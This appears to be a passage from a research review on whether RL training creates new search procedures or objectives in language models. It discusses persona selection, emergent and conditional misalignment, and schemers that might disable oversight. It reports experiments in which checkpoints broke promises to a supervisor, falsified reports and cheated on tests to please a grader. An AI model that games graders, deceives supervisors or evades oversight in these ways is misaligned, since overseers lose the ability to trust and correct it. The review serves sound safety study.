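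Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller components preserve these abilities, but the scaling might also have caused the damage. The largest component is only a small part of the full update and would have had little effect without amplification. If it accounted for 5% of the sum of squared changes, for example, the researchers would have had to make it about 4.5 times larger to match the full update's size.

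This also explains why an update can look simple in one study and complex in another. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, but rank counts every nonzero component, however small. A single component can matter most for performance in mathematics even if thousands of others make up most of the change.

Even the simplified rank-1 update to Qwen2.5-7B contains 196 adjustments, one for each of the seven main matrices in each of its 28 layers. The earlier adjustments change the inputs to the later ones.

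### Why a small edit can change behaviour a lot

Size alone is a poor guide to the effect of weight changes, because training selects changes that work together, and even small ones can add up. Suppose a unit in the network has 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and training changes every weight by 0.001. The unit's output moves by about 4.1 if all the changes push it the same way, but typically by only about 0.06 if their directions are random.

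A small change in token probabilities can also have large consequences. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, a slight shift can determine whether the model gives an answer or checks it, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

"Small" is relative, too. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that changed come to about 94 billion.

Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of a network in a way that changed its weights but left its outputs the same. Since weights can change a great deal without changing behaviour, counting how many changed cannot show whether RL created a new procedure.

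### What a new search procedure would look like

To find a new search procedure, researchers would have to identify what the network represents about its current attempt and show that this representation controls what it does next. Countdown would be a good first task to study. Suppose the target is 35 and the model has just tried 7 × 4 + 9, which gives 37. A network that searches might represent that the attempt missed by 2, and that representation might cause it to start again.

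Researchers could test this with activation patching, replacing the activations that represent the miss with ones from a successful attempt. If the model then stops and gives 37 as its answer, its internal evaluation was controlling the search. If it still tries another equation, it may just be making several attempts regardless of the result.

They would then repeat the experiment on the base model, using a prompt with examples of failed attempts followed by new ones. There are several possible results:

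| What the base model does | What RL probably added |
|---|---|
| Represents the miss and uses it to decide whether to try again | More frequent use of an existing search procedure |
| Represents the miss, but changing the representation has no effect on its next step | A connection between existing parts |
| Does not represent the miss | A new way of evaluating attempts |

The second and third results would each be evidence of a new procedure. Copies of the model saved throughout training could show when the change happened, and a training run with random rewards could show whether the change depended on rewarding correct answers.

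A negative result for the base model would need careful interpretation, because the researcher might have looked in the wrong layer, or the base model might represent the miss in a form that a simple vector can't capture. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study, where the low recovery for distilled models could mean either that distillation changed how the models reason or that the method failed to find the right vectors.

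## What the evidence implies about a learned optimizer

If the Countdown experiment showed that RL had taught a network to evaluate its failed attempts, researchers would know that training had added part of a search, but not what the search was for. The prompt supplied the target of 35, and on this problem the network would reach the same equation whether it was searching for what the user asks for, what the answer checker accepts, or what a diligent student would write next.

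Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer requires both a search and a represented objective that guides the search. The origin of the search is therefore a separate question from the origin of the objective.

### Four ways to get an optimizer

| Search | Objective | What researchers would find |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the base model | Already in the base model | With the right prompt, the base model tries options, evaluates them and pursues the same end as the trained model. Training makes this the default. |
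| Already in the base model | Added by RL | The base model searches equally well, but for whatever end the text in front of it suggests. The trained model pursues one end, such as a high score, across very different prompts. |
| Added by RL | Already in the base model | The base model favours the same end in simple choices, but its failed attempts do not guide its next ones. The trained model's do. |
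| Added by RL | Added by RL | No practical prompt brings out either one in the base model. Both appear in copies saved during training, possibly at different times. |

Some models would fit none of these rows, because their behaviour comes from a collection of habits that serves no single objective.

The phrase "already in the base model" is hard to define for an objective. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the continuation, David puts his own ambition first and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent David's goal, and it could presumably represent almost any other goal a character might have.

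RL will therefore seldom add an objective that the base model could not represent, but it can change which objective governs the model's output and in how many situations. The dispute about objectives is similar to the one about problem-solving. In both, some researchers think that training selects from what pretraining supplied, and others think that it builds something new.

### What follows from sharpening, and from new skills

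Even if RL only sharpens the base model, it could still produce a learned optimizer if the base model can already search. Some people argue that every large language model since GPT-3 has been a weak optimizer, because it can work out a task from a few examples in its prompt and then perform it. That is a loose use of "optimizer". A model that sees three English words with their French translations and then translates a fourth has adapted to the task, but it may not have compared any candidate answers.

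The argument is stronger if it starts from the people whose writing the model predicts. To continue the record of a chess game between strong players, a model has to produce moves that help one of them win. Marks and colleagues call simulating such characters a kind of "meta-agency" that training can direct towards many goals. It remains unclear whether the model compares possible moves or just recognizes good ones.

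Sharpening could also make a model search routinely when it used to do so rarely, as when it learns to keep retrying after failed attempts. Training would then have added no new kind of response, but the deployed model would nearly always search, and the risks that Hubinger and colleagues describe depend on what the deployed model does.

Evidence that RL taught a model new skills wouldn't show that it installed an optimizer either. A coding model might learn to read an error message, recall the usual cause and apply the usual repair. It could then fix programs that its base model never fixed, without comparing two repairs. The model that learned to nest string functions also gained a skill that involved no search. Even a model that learns to search may have no lasting objective, because each prompt can supply a new target.

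High scores also do not show which objective a model has learned. The maze agent, for example, could learn to seek either doors or red things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in language models, which might aim to do what the developer intended or what the grader (the automated process that scores responses) rewards. Suppose the grader is wrong about 10 tasks in 1,000. Models with these two aims could behave identically on the other 990, but the model that follows the grader scores higher on those 10, so if training favours either model, it favours that one.

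Højmark and colleagues note that a model can consistently act in ways that earn high reward without representing reward at all, so we shouldn't assume that the reward becomes the model's objective.

### Aims selected from pretraining

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think an AI assistant's aims come largely from personas, the characters that the network learned to simulate in pretraining. These can resemble real people, fictional characters or AI systems. Post-training (all training after pretraining) then brings out and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits and goals explain much of what users see. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and call their version the persona selection model.

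Under this model, reinforcing any response to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

This would explain emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began to express a desire to harm people. A person who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training on the code also strengthened those other traits. The broad misalignment disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Writing insecure code on request is evidence of following instructions rather than malice.

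In versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way, researchers also found an internal feature that they could strengthen or weaken to produce more or less of the bad behaviour. The same feature becomes active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing feature.

These experiments are good evidence that training can change a model's apparent aims through characters it learned earlier. But the insecure-code experiment trained models to imitate written examples, so it doesn't show what happens in a long RL run that rewards only outcomes.

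Another experiment shows that post-training can affect more than the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued the user's text. In one version, where heads led to the preferred task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the message, while the base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability.

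Marks and colleagues think either that the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text or that the network itself may have acquired preferences. In both cases, the model had come to favour different outcomes. The experiment can't show how much of this change came from outcome-based RL, because it compared the base model with the finished model.

### How complete is the account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They point out that RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, as it did in networks that learned chess, shogi and Go from scratch.

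They give two reasons language models might be different. Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, which is the sharpening view. And a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can adapt that ability more easily than build a new one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

Marks and colleagues call the evidence for the first reason poorly understood. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. In another, small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect this reason to weaken as post-training grows, but are less sure about the second. Their impression, which they did not measure, was that persona selection had not become a worse guide to behaviour after developers substantially scaled up post-training in 2025. Anthropic's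 *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, also lists as open questions whether the account is complete and whether it will remain a good one.

Their paper describes a range of possibilities. At one end, the network has no aims of its own and only runs the characters, as an operating system runs programs. At the other, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask, like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. In between, training has built a simple mechanism, or router, that switches between characters.

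Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. Training might produce a version of Alice who lies, or a router that switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. With the router, neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the system still deceives the user. An auditor who examined only the characters' intentions would miss the deception.

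### Beyond the characters in the data

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay from an online forum about AI risk, accepts persona selection as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. According to the essay, pretraining data contains no real examples of artificial superintelligence (ASI), so a model that RL makes superintelligent has to extrapolate how its character would behave.

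The essay describes reasoning as proposing answers and choosing among them, and the character can influence both steps. If a baby is in the way of a robot making coffee, a friendly character might never think of kicking the baby aside, or might reject the idea after considering the result. RL makes the proposing and choosing more effective. Eventually the model may have to evaluate options that no person or fictional character ever considered, using concepts that no human has. The essay argues that RL on mathematics and programming would extend the character's values to such cases differently from how people would extend their own values if they had grown wiser by a process they endorsed.

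No experiment supports this argument, and readers raised good objections. One pointed out that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either. Another expected the motivations reinforced throughout training to persist, because a model would not suddenly become superintelligent and have to guess at a new character. The essay gives a reason to doubt that pretraining data would determine a very capable model's aims, but it is less convincing about what those aims would become, since without examples they could either drift or persist.

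*PerMix-RLVR (2026)* compares how much current models' performance changes when prompts assign them different personas. Performance was most stable in a model trained with outcome-based RL. The paper also reports that such training makes models less faithful to an assigned persona, based on tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems in the character of a kindergartener.

Rewarding correct answers could plausibly weaken a character who should answer incorrectly, but the stability comparison can't attribute its results to RL alone because some of the models came from different developers and differed in other ways. The results are also about characters assigned by a prompt, and a model could become worse at playing a kindergartener while its default character stayed the same or grew stronger.

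### A different character for each training context

*RL creates split personas*, another forum essay, argues that heavy RL teaches a model to adopt whichever character earns the most reward in a given context. The character includes both what the model values and what it treats as true.

If some programming environments reward cheating on the tests, training in them makes the model more inclined to cheat, both in general and specifically in environments of that kind. Other training, in which cheating earns nothing, cancels much of the general tendency. It has little effect on the specific one because it rarely covers the same environments. The model could then behave well in ordinary conversations but cheat in complex programming tasks.

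The essay applies this to an incident Anthropic reported. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that if it was connected to the real internet, publishing a certain software package would be a real attack. It then concluded that it was in a simulation because it did not recognize the certificate authorities securing its connections, although they were genuine. According to the essay, RL could encourage such conclusions if training never penalized a model for attacking a real target, because concluding that a target was real would never have increased its reward.

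The essay explicitly presents a framework without new experiments. Its main experimental support comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. In one mixture, 20% of the examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

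The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the code in its training. Prompts of this kind could still produce misaligned answers when the insecure code was followed by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 good conversations.

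Training can therefore make a model behave differently in different contexts, and a standard test can miss the difference. But Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, and they found that the effect tended to be smaller when the model itself generated the training responses, as it does in RL. Outcome-based RL might produce smaller differences than these experiments suggest, or larger ones because the runs are much longer.

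### Aims selected by reward

Mallen and Shlegeris start from the selection process instead of the characters. Their behavioral selection model asks which patterns of thought inside a network would cause training to keep and strengthen them. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds that would do well:

| Kind of pattern | What it aims for | Why training keeps it |
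|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake | It does whatever training reinforces |
| Schemer | Some other long-term goal | It earns reward in order to keep its influence until deployment |
| Kludge | A collection of stand-ins for reward, such as flattering users or writing code that only fits the tests | The stand-ins earned reward on the training tasks |

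At their best, all three behave the same way in training, including cheating when it increases reward, but they would behave differently after deployment. A schemer might try to disable human oversight if it had the chance. A kludge would be unlikely to pursue a strategy so unlike its training, because its stand-ins for reward work only in familiar situations.

This account is compatible with persona selection, since a character from the pretraining data could be a fitness-seeker. But the behavioral selection model gives more weight to which patterns the reward favours, wherever they came from. It is an argument, not an experimental result. The follow-up acknowledges that it leaves out the effects of a model reflecting on its own aims, which might matter most, and that aims may change after deployment as models gain memory and communicate with one another.

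*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* concludes that if several motives fit a model's ordinary behaviour equally well, collecting more of that behaviour will not distinguish between them. Researchers need evidence from inside the network, or experiments that change the situation so that the motives lead to different actions.

### Measuring an aim during an RL run

Højmark and colleagues carried out an experiment of the second kind. They wanted to know whether a model follows what its grader rewards when users or developers want something else. Their method has three steps:

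1. They fine-tune one copy of the model on synthetic news articles, memos and other documents. In these documents, the grader prefers one way of building a list in Python (a comprehension) and users prefer another (a loop).
2. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
3. Both copies write code, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

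If R₁ and R₂ are the rates for the first and second copy, the measure is

gap = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. It matters that the two preferences conflict, because a model that serves users might otherwise follow the grader's preference by treating it as the users' own.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned toward the grader.

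The next test used four checkpoints from the RL run behind OpenAI's o3, none of which had any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run. The gaps between pairs without the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either break the promise or fail the task. These are the percentages of attempts in which it broke the promise:

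| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the first set of documents made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high as the second set did, and at the late checkpoint about 68 times as high. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

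This is the best experimental evidence in this report that RL can change the purpose a model's behaviour serves. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from a single RL run and mostly short programming tasks, and that fine-tuning on the documents might have had side effects. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with outcome-based RL on coding tasks where cheating was possible. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

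The results are evidence against the late o3 checkpoint being only a kludge, a collection of habits that earned reward in training. Such a collection should not change its coding style when new documents describe a different grader. The experiment can't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, because both would follow the grader's preferences while it had power over them.

The experiment also doesn't show whether RL created this aim or selected it from what the base model had already learned. Højmark and colleagues did not test o3's base model, and pretraining data must contain many examples of people writing what an examiner wants to read. The experiment doesn't show any search either. A model could follow the grader's preference by a simple learned rule, without comparing alternatives, and so have something like an objective without being a learned optimizer.

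"RL creates split personas" suggests that following the grader is only part of what happens. For example, a model could learn through RL to answer with a single token whenever a prompt contains the word "banana", without representing a grader who likes such answers. The essay also speculates, with about 30% confidence, that talk about graders is partly an excuse that models learn to write before doing whatever earns reward. That could explain some of the written reasoning, but it less naturally explains the coding results, where changing the grader's supposed preference changed what the model did.

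### Predictions for heavier RL, and what they mean for safety

The positions make different predictions about training runs with much more RL:

| Position | What should happen to aims | Where safety work would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | They stay recognizably human, and the Assistant's traits continue to predict behaviour in new situations | Characters in the training data, and what each rewarded response implies about the Assistant |
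| Characters stretched beyond the data | They become harder to predict as the model gains abilities that no character in the data had | How training extends a character's values to unfamiliar choices |
| Split characters | They differ more between contexts, while ordinary tests continue to look good | Flawed training environments, and tests that resemble them |
| Behavioral selection | They come to include whatever patterns are best at earning reward and surviving training | The reward itself, and tests that separate motives |

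If training mostly selects aims, developers can do a lot to shape them before RL begins. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. They cite an experiment in which more descriptions of harmful AI behaviour in pretraining led to more harmful behaviour after post-training, while more descriptions of good behaviour had the opposite effect. They also expect auditors to be able to find dangerous traits inside the network, because the trained model would represent deception in much the same way as the base model represents deceptive people.

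If RL creates new aims, that work will help less. Better characters in the data would not remove an objective that a flawed reward had created, and the base model's representations might be a poor guide to that objective. Developers would do better to fix the reward and the training environments, and to test copies of the model saved during RL training.

The two approaches overlap because reward also selects the persona. By Marks and colleagues' rule, rewarding a model for cheating makes the Assistant more like a character who cheats. So even a developer who fully accepts persona selection has reason to find and remove environments that reward cheating, or to change the prompts in those environments so that the rewarded behaviour no longer implies a dishonest character.

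Developers can also use RL to reinforce a character directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* describes how Reflection did this, citing the idea that post-training selects an assistant persona. Reflection first fine-tuned its model on examples of the Beam character, half of them with a generic system prompt. It then used RL on questions about the model's identity, including attempts to change it, and a judge scored the answers. If post-training selects a persona, this should make Beam's behaviour more consistent in general. If RL instead splits characters by context, Beam could keep its identity when someone asks about it and still behave differently in a long programming task.

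More of the usual safety training could even be misleading if a model aims to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may learn what graders reward in the situations that training covers, while its underlying aim stays the same. It would then pass safety tests the way it passes programming tests, by doing what the grader rewards.

One reader of the split-personas essay suggested that RL environments include tests that no honest solution could pass, so that a pass would reveal cheating and training could penalize it. The reader also warned that the model might learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect, or to cheat only where it finds no sign of such a test.
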